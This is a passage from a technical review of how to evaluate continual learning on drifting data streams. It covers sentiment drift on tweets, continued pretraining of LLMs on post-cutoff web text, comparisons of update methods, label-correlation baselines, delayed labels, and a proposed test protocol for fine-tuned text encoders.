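In a second collection, tweets about company mergers, every version's score dropped sharply in the same later period. The self-trained models recovered in the next period, after tweets from the difficult one had entered their buffers. The dates alone don't show the cause of the drop, which could have been a contested takeover, a different mix of companies or inconsistent labelling. Chuang and colleagues tested only on later periods, so their results provide no evidence about forgetting.

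The 2023 LongEval competition tested how the performance of sentiment classifiers changes over time. Teams received about 50,000 automatically labelled tweets from 2016, and the organisers tested the teams' systems on human-labelled tweets from 2016, 2018 and 2021. *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis* (Medina-Alias and Şimşek, 2023) compares fine-tuned models with a GPT-3 model that received only prompts, which contained instructions and in one case 15 labelled examples. The table gives macro F1 scores.

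| Model | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| T5 base, fine-tuned | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.697 |
| T5 large, fine-tuned | 0.747 | 0.682 | 0.725 |
| Small GPT-3, fine-tuned | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
| Large GPT-3, instructions only | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| Large GPT-3, 15 examples | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

T5 base won the competition, and Medina-Alias and Şimşek tested T5 large afterwards. The prompted models declined most, by about 9% on average over the two later years, compared with 6 to 7% for T5. This would be odd if outdated training labels were the cause, because the model given only instructions had not trained on the 2016 labels. Four of the six models also did better on 2021 than on 2018, so the test sets probably differ in difficulty. Nobody trained a comparison model on tweets from 2018 or 2021, so the results can't confirm this.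 The 2018 tweets also predate the models themselves, as RoBERTa and T5 appeared in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

Medina-Alias and Şimşek also tracked T5 during fine-tuning. After a few hundred steps, it had learned to stop answering "neutral", which was not one of the two allowed labels. Further training lowered its scores on the later years. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting of what T5 had learned in pretraining, but overfitting to the tweets from 2016 would produce the same decline. Re-testing T5 on its pretraining task could have distinguished the two explanations.

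Another entrant, Ninalga (2023), in *Keeping in Time*, put the date in front of each tweet to give the model information about time and added self-training, for an overall score of 0.692 against 0.703 for T5 base. According to the *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab on Longitudinal Evaluation*, 25 teams registered for the classification task in 2024, but only four took part in it. The 2025 edition, which Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) describe in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, had two search tasks and no text classification.

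### Continued training on web pages from after the cutoff

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six generative models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The knowledge cutoff was August 2024 for Gemma 3 and December 2023 for the other five. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and ran from each model's cutoff, or shortly after it, to mid-2025. In the main experiment, the models trained on next-token prediction, using a subset of about 6 billion tokens with high quality ratings.

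The test questions came from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns daily news into true/false and multiple-choice questions. Questions about events after a model's cutoff test what it has newly learned, and those about earlier events test retention. The table lists the changes in macro F1 (on a 0 to 1 scale) for each model's best training setting. Reporting the best setting probably makes the updates look a little better than they are.

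| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change on new events | Change on old events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Models that had already trained on more text per weight tended to gain less, except for Llama-3.1-8B. With only six models, the correlation is not statistically significant. When Öncel and colleagues repeated the training of two models, the scores differed by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise.

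More individual answers changed than the averages show. On true/false questions about old events, updating OLMo2-1B changed 20.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 12.3% from right to wrong. The model had answered about 55% correctly before the update, so it lost more than a fifth of its correct answers even though its accuracy rose. Across 191 trained versions of the models, those that gained more correct answers also lost more, at a rate of roughly 0.6 for each one gained. Öncel and colleagues conclude that forgetting occurs but that learning outweighs it.

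Guessing could produce much of this pattern. A model that guessed at random before and after an update would change 25% of its answers from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong without having forgotten anything. OLMo2-1B's accuracy was not far from chance. Llama-3.1-8B started at 74%, gained 8.2% and lost 8.5%, but guessing alone could explain even those changes. A model that reliably answers 48% of the questions correctly and guesses the rest would also score 74%, with 26 points coming from lucky guesses. Asking each question in several wordings would help separate lost knowledge from changed guesses.

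Gains on some tests of old abilities also partly offset losses on others, and every model's average over thirteen standard tests stayed within one percentage point of its original score. OLMo2-7B averaged 73% before and after, but its score fell from 64% to 58% on a test of common sense and from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic, while it rose from 79% to 84% on yes/no questions about short passages. OLMo2-1B lost seven points on common sense. The two OLMo2 models were among those that learned most from the new text.

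Öncel and colleagues also trained on 40 billion tokens selected with a lower quality threshold. This made no difference for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma. OLMo2-1B gained another 0.02 in macro F1 on the news questions but lost two more points on common sense and three on arithmetic. Öncel and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. However, they did not train a model on 6 billion tokens of lower-quality text, so the experiment shows that the extra text added little but not that quality was the reason.

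The learning rate mattered too. Gemma did best on the news questions at 3 × 10⁻⁵. At ten times that rate, the gains on those questions disappeared, although its average on the standard tests kept rising, from 46 to 52%. In the same run, its arithmetic score fell from 55 to 47%. Low-rank adaptation with a high enough rank did about as well as training all the weights.

Öncel and colleagues also updated Llama-3.2-3B in three rounds, each with text from half a year. After each round, they tested it on every period, which gives a matrix of macro F1 scores by training period and test period.

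| Version of the model | 2020–2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.536 | 0.482 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| After text from early 2024 | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| After text from late 2024 | 0.550 | 0.512 | 0.538 | 0.576 |
| After text from early 2025 | 0.535 | 0.503 | 0.545 | 0.589 |

After the last round, the score on early 2024 was 0.003 lower than right after training on that period, and the score on late 2024 was 0.007 higher. The score on questions from before the cutoff ended where it had started, though 0.017 below its peak. Given the variation between repeated runs, there is no clear sign of forgetting. A single update on all the text gave similar final scores.

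In the same matrix, training on text from early 2024 raised the score on early 2024 by 0.024 but the score on early 2025 by 0.059, even though the text was written before the events of 2025. The model made over 70% of its final gain on early 2025 before it had trained on any text from that period. Öncel and colleagues similarly found that five of six models improved on questions taken from pages published after all the training text. They interpret this as a sign that the models' knowledge and reasoning became better aligned with the present. The models may also just have become better at answering this kind of question, in which case the gains overstate how many new facts they learned.

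Repeated pages in the new text may explain why there was so little forgetting. Only about 30 to 40% of its web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were repeat visits to known pages, some of them unchanged, so the update included a good deal of unplanned replay. Öncel and colleagues argue that web data arrives this way in practice and that a strictly new collection is infeasible because most developers keep their training data secret. Their result is therefore relevant to companies that update on web crawls, but a stream of guest reviews has no such repetition because each guest writes a new review. Training only on the pages with new addresses would at least test the explanation.

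### Eight update methods under one protocol

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways to update one model, Qwen3-8B. Most of them trained on 500 examples per stage.

| Approach | Methods | What the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA, ACE | Instructions or notes that the model reads before each question |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All weights; SDFT also keeps the outputs close to those of the previous version |
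| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All weights, using scores for the model's own answers |
| Compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A compact trained memory, or weight changes that last for one input |

In the domain-shift test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, even though it changes no weights. Rewriting the instructions for biology displaced the ones that worked for finance. SDFT was the only method whose final scores on all three tasks were at least as good as before training.

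A second test used facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and a separate set of unchanged facts to measure retention. The changed facts are a case of real drift, because the question stays the same while the correct answer changes. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, while GRPO learned some of the changes without a lasting loss. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26, a difference of three answers on the 50 test questions.

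Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the researchers revised the data and the scoring. Many of the Wikipedia edits had changed only formatting or the order of a list, and the scoring had counted a nearly correct answer as either fully right or fully wrong. The researchers removed such edits from the training facts, wrote new questions and gave partial credit. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then stayed flat, but it did not learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, where the original model scored 0.17 in SDPO's comparison. Because the researchers changed all three things together, it is unclear whether training on noisy facts had damaged the model or the first test had mismeasured it.

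In the third test, the data drifted slowly over several years. The model was trained on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. With GRPO, accuracy fell on both past and future years, presumably because share prices are a noisy reward. With SDFT, accuracy stayed near 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones.

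That 62% is weak evidence of forward transfer. Each year had 50 test reports, so when only one future year remained to test on, the standard error was about seven points. In a year when most shares fell, a model that usually answered "down" would beat 50% without learning anything from the reports. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining text probably included news about how these companies fared. The Wikipedia changes avoid this problem because they are more recent than the model.

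No method did best on every test because the tests reward opposite behaviour. Keeping the model close to its previous version protects old skills when it learns a new subject, but makes it harder to replace an answer that has become wrong. Learning from rewards can replace an outdated answer if the reward is reliable, but misleads the model if the reward is mostly luck. The exact ranking is less reliable because the comparison covers one model and the learning rates differed up to tenfold between methods.

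### New text in the context instead of the weights

A model can also take in new text as part of its input. Its weights stay the same, so the new text cannot overwrite what they store. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works with a benchmark called OAKS. A model receives a long text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after every piece. The correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average. The texts are synthetic stories and 39 novels, so they contain no natural drift over calendar time, but the time of every change is known.

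Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the 14 models, answered 66.3% of the questions correctly on the synthetic stories and 75.5% on the novels. On the stories, its accuracy was 70.3% for questions whose answers seldom changed and 55.6% for those whose answers changed often. Searching the earlier text and supplying only the relevant passages, instead of all of it, made little difference on average across the models.

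Kim and colleagues sorted the errors on the synthetic stories by when they happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, was right 56.2% of the time. The errors divide as follows, as shares of all answers:

- In 5.1%, the model had not yet noticed a change that it later picked up.
- In 7.0%, it missed the new state entirely, from one change to the next.
- In 31.8%, it had already given the correct answer and then lost it, although the answer was still valid.

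In most of its errors, therefore, the model had found the right answer and then lost it as more text arrived, rather than missing the update. To a user, this looks much like forgetting. Turning on the reasoning mode cut the share of entirely missed states from 22.3% to 7.0%, but errors after a correct answer rose from 28.3% to 31.8%.

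## Tests of the test-then-train score itself

A system can get a good next-item score without using its input. Hammoud and colleagues showed this with a "blind" classifier that predicts the most common label among the last k items. With k = 1, it repeats the previous label, and it was right 50% of the time on their stream of landmark photographs, which has 10,788 classes. Random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time. On CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs that a model must match to about 700 locations, the blind classifier reached 17% with k = 10, compared with 2% for guessing.

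It succeeds because photographs with the same label arrive in bursts, probably since people upload several pictures of a place at once. A model can therefore predict the next label correctly without being able to recognise places.

### Label correlation and near-future accuracy

A neural network can learn the same shortcut if it trains mainly on the newest items. Hammoud and colleagues compared networks that trained on the most recent images with one that trained on images drawn at random from everything seen so far. The table gives accuracy in percent. Retention is accuracy on held-out images from the whole period.

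| Training images and trained part | Landmarks, next item | Landmarks, retention | CLOC, next item | CLOC, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent, last layer only | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Most recent, whole network | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random past, whole network | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

Near-future accuracy was proposed to remove the shortcut. After a model has trained on items up to t, it is tested on item t + 1 + S instead of item t + 1. S is the smallest shift at which the blind classifier did no better than guessing, because a longer shift would allow more real drift between training and test. S was 256 for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC.

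Networks trained on recent images had scored higher, but on the landmarks they lost about 70 points and fell behind networks trained on random past images, whose scores stayed about the same.

Methods with good retention also tended to have good near-future accuracy, and Hammoud and colleagues conclude that keeping old knowledge helps a model adapt. This probably depends on old classes coming back, as they do when tourists keep photographing the same landmarks. If an older kind of text never returned, near-future accuracy would not measure how well the model remembered it. Even on the landmark images, the two measures sometimes gave different results. A network trained on half recent and half random images had about the same near-future accuracy as one trained only on random images, but lower retention.

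Near-future accuracy also fails to show fast adaptation. After an abrupt drift, models that have not yet trained on any post-drift item predict roughly the first S items. In the class-swap simulation, the SVM learned the reversed labels within about a hundred reviews. With a shift of 16,384, it would still mislabel nearly all of the first 16,384 reviews after the swap.

### Do text streams share the problem?

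For text, the equivalent of the blind classifier is a no-text baseline that predicts each label from the labels before it. Suppose neighbouring labels are independent and a class makes up a share p of the stream. A baseline that repeats the previous label predicts this class with frequency p and is right about it with frequency p², so the F1 score of the class is 2p²/(p + p) = p. Macro F1 is the average of the class scores, and the shares add up to 1, so it equals 1 divided by the number of classes, whatever the proportions. On a 100-point scale, that is 33.3 for Airbnb, which has three classes, and 20 for Yelp, which has five.

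The systems without fine-tuning scored 75.13 and 44.60, so they must have used the text unless consecutive labels on these streams are strongly correlated. That seems unlikely, because consecutive reviews usually come from different guests and concern different hosts or businesses. Strong correlation is more likely in news, where many articles in a row can cover one event, and in tweets about a football match, where a goal changes the mood of thousands of people at once.

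Simulated drift can create correlation between consecutive labels. Under class shift on Airbnb, one label covers about 95% of the reviews in each quarter of the stream. Repeating the previous label then gives an F1 of 88 for the negative and neutral labels and 93 for the positive one, a cumulative macro F1 of about 90. The random forest without a drift detector scored 81.3, below this baseline that ignores the text, while the SVM scored 96.8.

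Researchers in stream mining call the problem temporal dependence. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, discuss the same baseline under the name No-Change. On one dataset it was right 43% of the time with the original data and 75% with a reordered version. They also describe a measure called Kappa-Temporal, which builds the baseline into the score:

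(accuracy − No-Change accuracy) / (1 − No-Change accuracy).

Kappa-Temporal is 0 for a system that is only as accurate as No-Change, which repeats the last label, and 1 for a perfect system. Most reviews in Airbnb without drift are positive, so No-Change would be right about 90.4% of the time if labels are independent. The SVM's accuracy of 97.2% then corresponds to a Kappa-Temporal of 0.71.

A check for any text stream could work as follows:

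1. Before each item, predict the most common label among the last k true labels. Try k = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and choose the best value on the first 5% of the stream.
2. Score these predictions with the same measures and windows as the real system.
3. Shuffle the labels within each window and score the baseline again. This shows what it would achieve with the same class proportions but no correlation.
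4. If the baseline does clearly better in the original order, increase the shift S until that advantage disappears, and report near-future accuracy at that shift as well.

### Labels that arrive late

Near-future accuracy equals the ordinary next-item score on a stream whose labels arrive S items late, if the system simply waits for them. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied such delays in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*. At each step, the model predicts labels for a new batch of images, receives the labels for the batch from d steps earlier, and trains on the images that have labels. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, as the delay grew.

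| Stream | Images per step | 0 to 10 steps late | 10 to 50 steps | 50 to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 128 | −4.4 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Landmarks | 64 | −7.9 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Satellite images | 128 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

On CLOC, accuracy fell from 20.2% without delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. Csaba and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to drift between training and test, and mention label correlation as a further explanation. The shifts Hammoud and colleagues found suggest that correlation mattered a great deal on the landmarks dataset. Nearly all of the loss there had occurred by a delay of ten steps, or 640 images, well past the shift of 256 images at which the blind classifier lost its advantage. On CLOC, accuracy kept falling as the delay grew to 100 steps, or 12,800 images, which is still short of the corresponding shift of 16,384.

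More training per step recovered only part of the loss. Csaba and colleagues also tried a dozen methods that learn from the new images before their labels arrive. With the same amount of computation, none of them did clearly better on these three streams than waiting for the labels. Their own method, which trains on the stored labelled images that look most similar to the newest unlabelled ones, did clearly better. With a delay of ten steps, it recovered the whole loss on the landmarks and a third of it on CLOC. An engineer could choose fine-tuning texts from a buffer in the same way, since the encoder has already computed their embeddings.

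Late labels can also distort the score. In an invented example, a system checks 900 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones. It classifies 95% of the harmless posts and 60% of the harmful ones correctly, so its accuracy is 91.5%. Moderators label the harmful posts first. When they have labelled all 100 harmful posts but only 300 harmless ones, accuracy on the labelled posts is about 86%, although the system has not changed. If moderators look only at posts that the system has flagged, the harmful posts it missed never get a label, so nobody can compute its recall.

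Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, estimate the part of the score that is missing while labels are delayed. Until an item's label arrives, they count the item using the model's calibrated class probabilities, which match how often each class really occurs. If the model classifies a post as harmless with a calibrated probability of 0.8, the post adds 0.8 to the correct predictions and 0.2 to the errors. In their tests, this corrected recall on some real datasets but only partly corrected precision and F1.

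The bias of the estimate depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. This is a serious weakness when judging an update, because fine-tuning can change the probabilities, and a system that has started assigning high probabilities to wrong answers would get a high provisional score. It is safer to wait for the true labels after an update.

### A stream that does not wait

Most test-then-train experiments pause the stream while the model trains, but Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) kept it running in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*. If a method takes k times as long to complete an update as the stream takes to deliver a batch, it updates the model only every k batches, and an older version makes the predictions in the meantime. They treated simple replay, which trains once on 128 new and 128 randomly chosen stored images, as exactly keeping up with the CLOC image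 stream.

| Method | Relative training cost | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 1 | 20.27 |
| ACE: replay with a modified loss | 1 | 19.42 |
| LwF: distillation from an earlier version | 1.33 | 18.69 |
| RWalk: penalty on changing important weights | 2 | 16.07 |
| MIR: selects which stored images to replay | 2.5 | 11.89 |
| PoLRS: trains three copies to set the learning rate | 3 | 13.59 |
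| GSS: selects which images to store | 6 | 9.10 |

Methods that need more computation might do better on a slower stream, so Ghunaim and colleagues also gave each method all the time it needed. RWalk then beat simple replay. But when they gave simple replay the same amount of computation as the other methods, to use for extra training steps, it beat every method they compared it with, including MIR by 11 points and GSS by 17. MIR and GSS use their extra computation to choose examples, which helped less than choosing at random and training more. On Airbnb and Yelp, too, choosing fine-tuning texts at random worked nearly as well as the more elaborate methods.

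Few reviews arrive at a rental site during an update, so giving the systems equal computation matters more than accounting for the delay. In Garcia's thesis, the slowest variant of Bi-SBERT took at least seven times as long per review as AdaNEN. A fair test would let the system with the frozen encoder use as much time, for example on a larger encoder or more training of its classifier.

### Why two fields report different scores

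Stream mining usually reports performance on the next item, while continual learning reports retention. Cossu and colleagues attribute this difference to the problems the two fields study. Stream mining researchers typically work with data that arrive in real time, such as sensor readings, and want good predictions under present conditions. If an old situation returns, the model learns it again. Continual learning often starts from a dataset too large to process at once, so the model reads it in parts. These parts belong to one problem and don't contradict each other, so forgetting any of them is a failure.

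*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical aim of continual learning as keeping the total expected loss over all tasks so far low, whereas a next-item score estimates the loss on current data only.

Test-then-train remains standard practice in stream mining. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa over the last 50 items, a very short window. With 50 independent items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is nearly six percentage points.

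In *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments*, Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues (2024) want to join the two approaches. They call test-then-train evaluation insufficient because it does not measure forgetting, and propose adding separate test sets. They also criticise the continual learning practice of testing on every past task, even those that will never matter again.

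An experiment by Cossu and colleagues supports that criticism. They kept the mix of handwritten digits constant but changed the question at each stage, such as from whether a digit is even to whether it is prime. All four methods they tested appeared to forget almost everything, with an average change in kappa between −0.85 and −1.06. Replay lost the least, but it had great difficulty learning each new rule because the stored digits still had their old labels. A retention test is therefore useful only when the old labels are still correct.

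### How the cut into periods changes the result

Unlike a next-item score, a retention test needs task boundaries, which someone has to choose when the data is a real stream. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*. They cut the same 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, and trained the same forecasting model on each version. The table shows forgetting, measured as the rise in squared error on earlier tasks (multiplied by 1,000).

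| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

Replay seems to cause more forgetting than plain fine-tuning when the stream is split into 9-day tasks, but less when the tasks last 30 or 44 days. Average error also depended on task length. For plain fine-tuning, it was 12.6 with 9-day tasks, 10.6 with 30-day tasks and 30.4 with 44-day tasks.

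Some of this variation may have little to do with learning. Filat and colleagues divided the quantity being forecast by its maximum within each task's training data, so the same traffic had a different scale in each version. Forty weeks also contain only about six tasks of 44 days, so a single unusual task could dominate the average. The results table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs. The experiment shows that conclusions can depend on how the stream is divided into tasks, but the size of the effect could be different for text.

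They also propose a check that requires no training. It moves each boundary by up to a day and measures how much the differences between tasks change. The 9-day tasks were the most sensitive, at 0.12, compared with 0.08 for 30 days and 0.06 for 44 days. But the 44-day tasks, which looked the most stable, produced the most extreme forgetting scores. It is safer to repeat the retention test with a few different cuts, such as by quarter and by year, and to trust only conclusions that hold for all of them.

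### The MAGIC Net protocol

Giannini, D'Andrea and Della Valle (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, applied both kinds of evaluation to the same runs. Their method, MAGIC Net, is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of items in order. After a detected drift it freezes its weights and learns multipliers between 0 and 1 for them, and it adds new weights only if that works better. The evaluation has four steps:

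1. Restart the next-item score after each drift, so that results from the previous concept do not dilute it.
2. Record the score after the first 6,400 items of the new concept (the "start") and again over the whole concept (the "end").
3. Keep the last 2,000 items of each concept out of training, and save a copy of the model when the concept ends.
4. Test every saved copy on the held-out items from its own concept and all earlier ones.

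Backward transfer is the average of R(i, j) − R(j, j) over all pairs with j < i, where R(i, j) is the score on concept j of the model copy saved after training on concept i. The usual version includes only the final model, but averaging over all the copies also captures forgetting that later training reverses.

The results below are Cohen's kappa scores on household electricity data, with perfect drift detection. The plain network has no protection against forgetting. The progressive network, cPNN, freezes its old weights and adds a new block after every detected drift.

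| Method | Start | End | Average over saved copies | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.86 |
| Progressive network | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.51 | −0.32 |
| MAGIC Net | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

By the end of a concept, the plain and progressive networks predicted the next items almost equally well, although the plain network had forgotten far more. The progressive network had a better "start" score, so some of the benefit of old knowledge was visible shortly after a drift. On weather data, the plain network scored higher than the progressive one at the end, 0.61 to 0.56, and again forgot more.

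The retention scores are somewhat too favorable to the two protected methods. Both keep several versions of their weights, and during the retention test they used the true labels of up to 500 test items to pick the best version. They needed some hint of this kind because the labelling rules contradicted each other, so no single version could follow them all. A company that wanted the same benefit would need fresh labels whenever an old kind of text returned.

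Label correlation can also distort a retention test. In one artificial stream, 86.74% of labels matched the previous one. A random forest that received the previous labels as extra inputs had a kappa of 0.73 at the start and end of concepts, an average of 0.73 over the saved copies, and a backward transfer of zero. With two equally common classes, always repeating the previous label gives a kappa of (0.8674 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.73. The forest had apparently learned only to repeat labels. It still had the best retention score of all the methods because the test items arrived in order and each came with the label before it.

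### A combined protocol for fine-tuning on text streams

These findings suggest the following way to test a fine-tuned encoder on a dated text stream:

1. Set aside about 2,000 labelled texts from each period and keep them out of all training. Check that the old labels are still valid.
2. At the update, copy the whole system. Fine-tune the encoder in one copy and leave it frozen in the other. Both classifiers keep learning from the same items.
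3. Deliver labels as late as they would arrive in real use, and let the old encoder make the predictions while the new one trains.
4. Run the no-text baseline on the same items.
5. Report accuracy and macro F1 for both copies and the baseline, cumulatively and for each window of 1,000 items.
6. Test both copies on the held-out texts right after the update and at the end of the stream. Present the texts in random order, without their labels, and don't let the classifiers learn from them.
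7. Fit a new classifier to each encoder on labelled old texts, and test it on the held-out ones.
8. Repeat everything at least five times with different update points, and compare the two copies within each run.

Each part guards against a different mistake:

| Part | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Blaming or crediting the update for a change in the stream |
| No-text baseline | Taking runs of equal labels for skill at reading text |
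| Windowed score | Missing a short drop, or damage late in the stream |
| Cumulative score | Ignoring the mistakes a system made before it recovered |
| Retention test | Missing a loss on texts that are not arriving now |
| Refitted classifier | Taking an outdated classifier for a damaged encoder |
| Paired runs | Taking differences between samples for an effect of the update |

The combination also helps an engineer decide what to do next. Suppose the fine-tuned copy does better on current reviews but is 15 points worse on 2019 reviews. If refitting the classifier closes most of that gap, the engineer can keep the new encoder and train the classifier on some old reviews. If the gap remains, the engineer could go back to the earlier version and mix old reviews into the next round of fine-tuning.

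The retention test would not take long. The Airbnb system needed 2.5 milliseconds per review, so testing each version on 2,000 texts from each of ten periods would take about 50 seconds, roughly as long as the fine-tuning itself.
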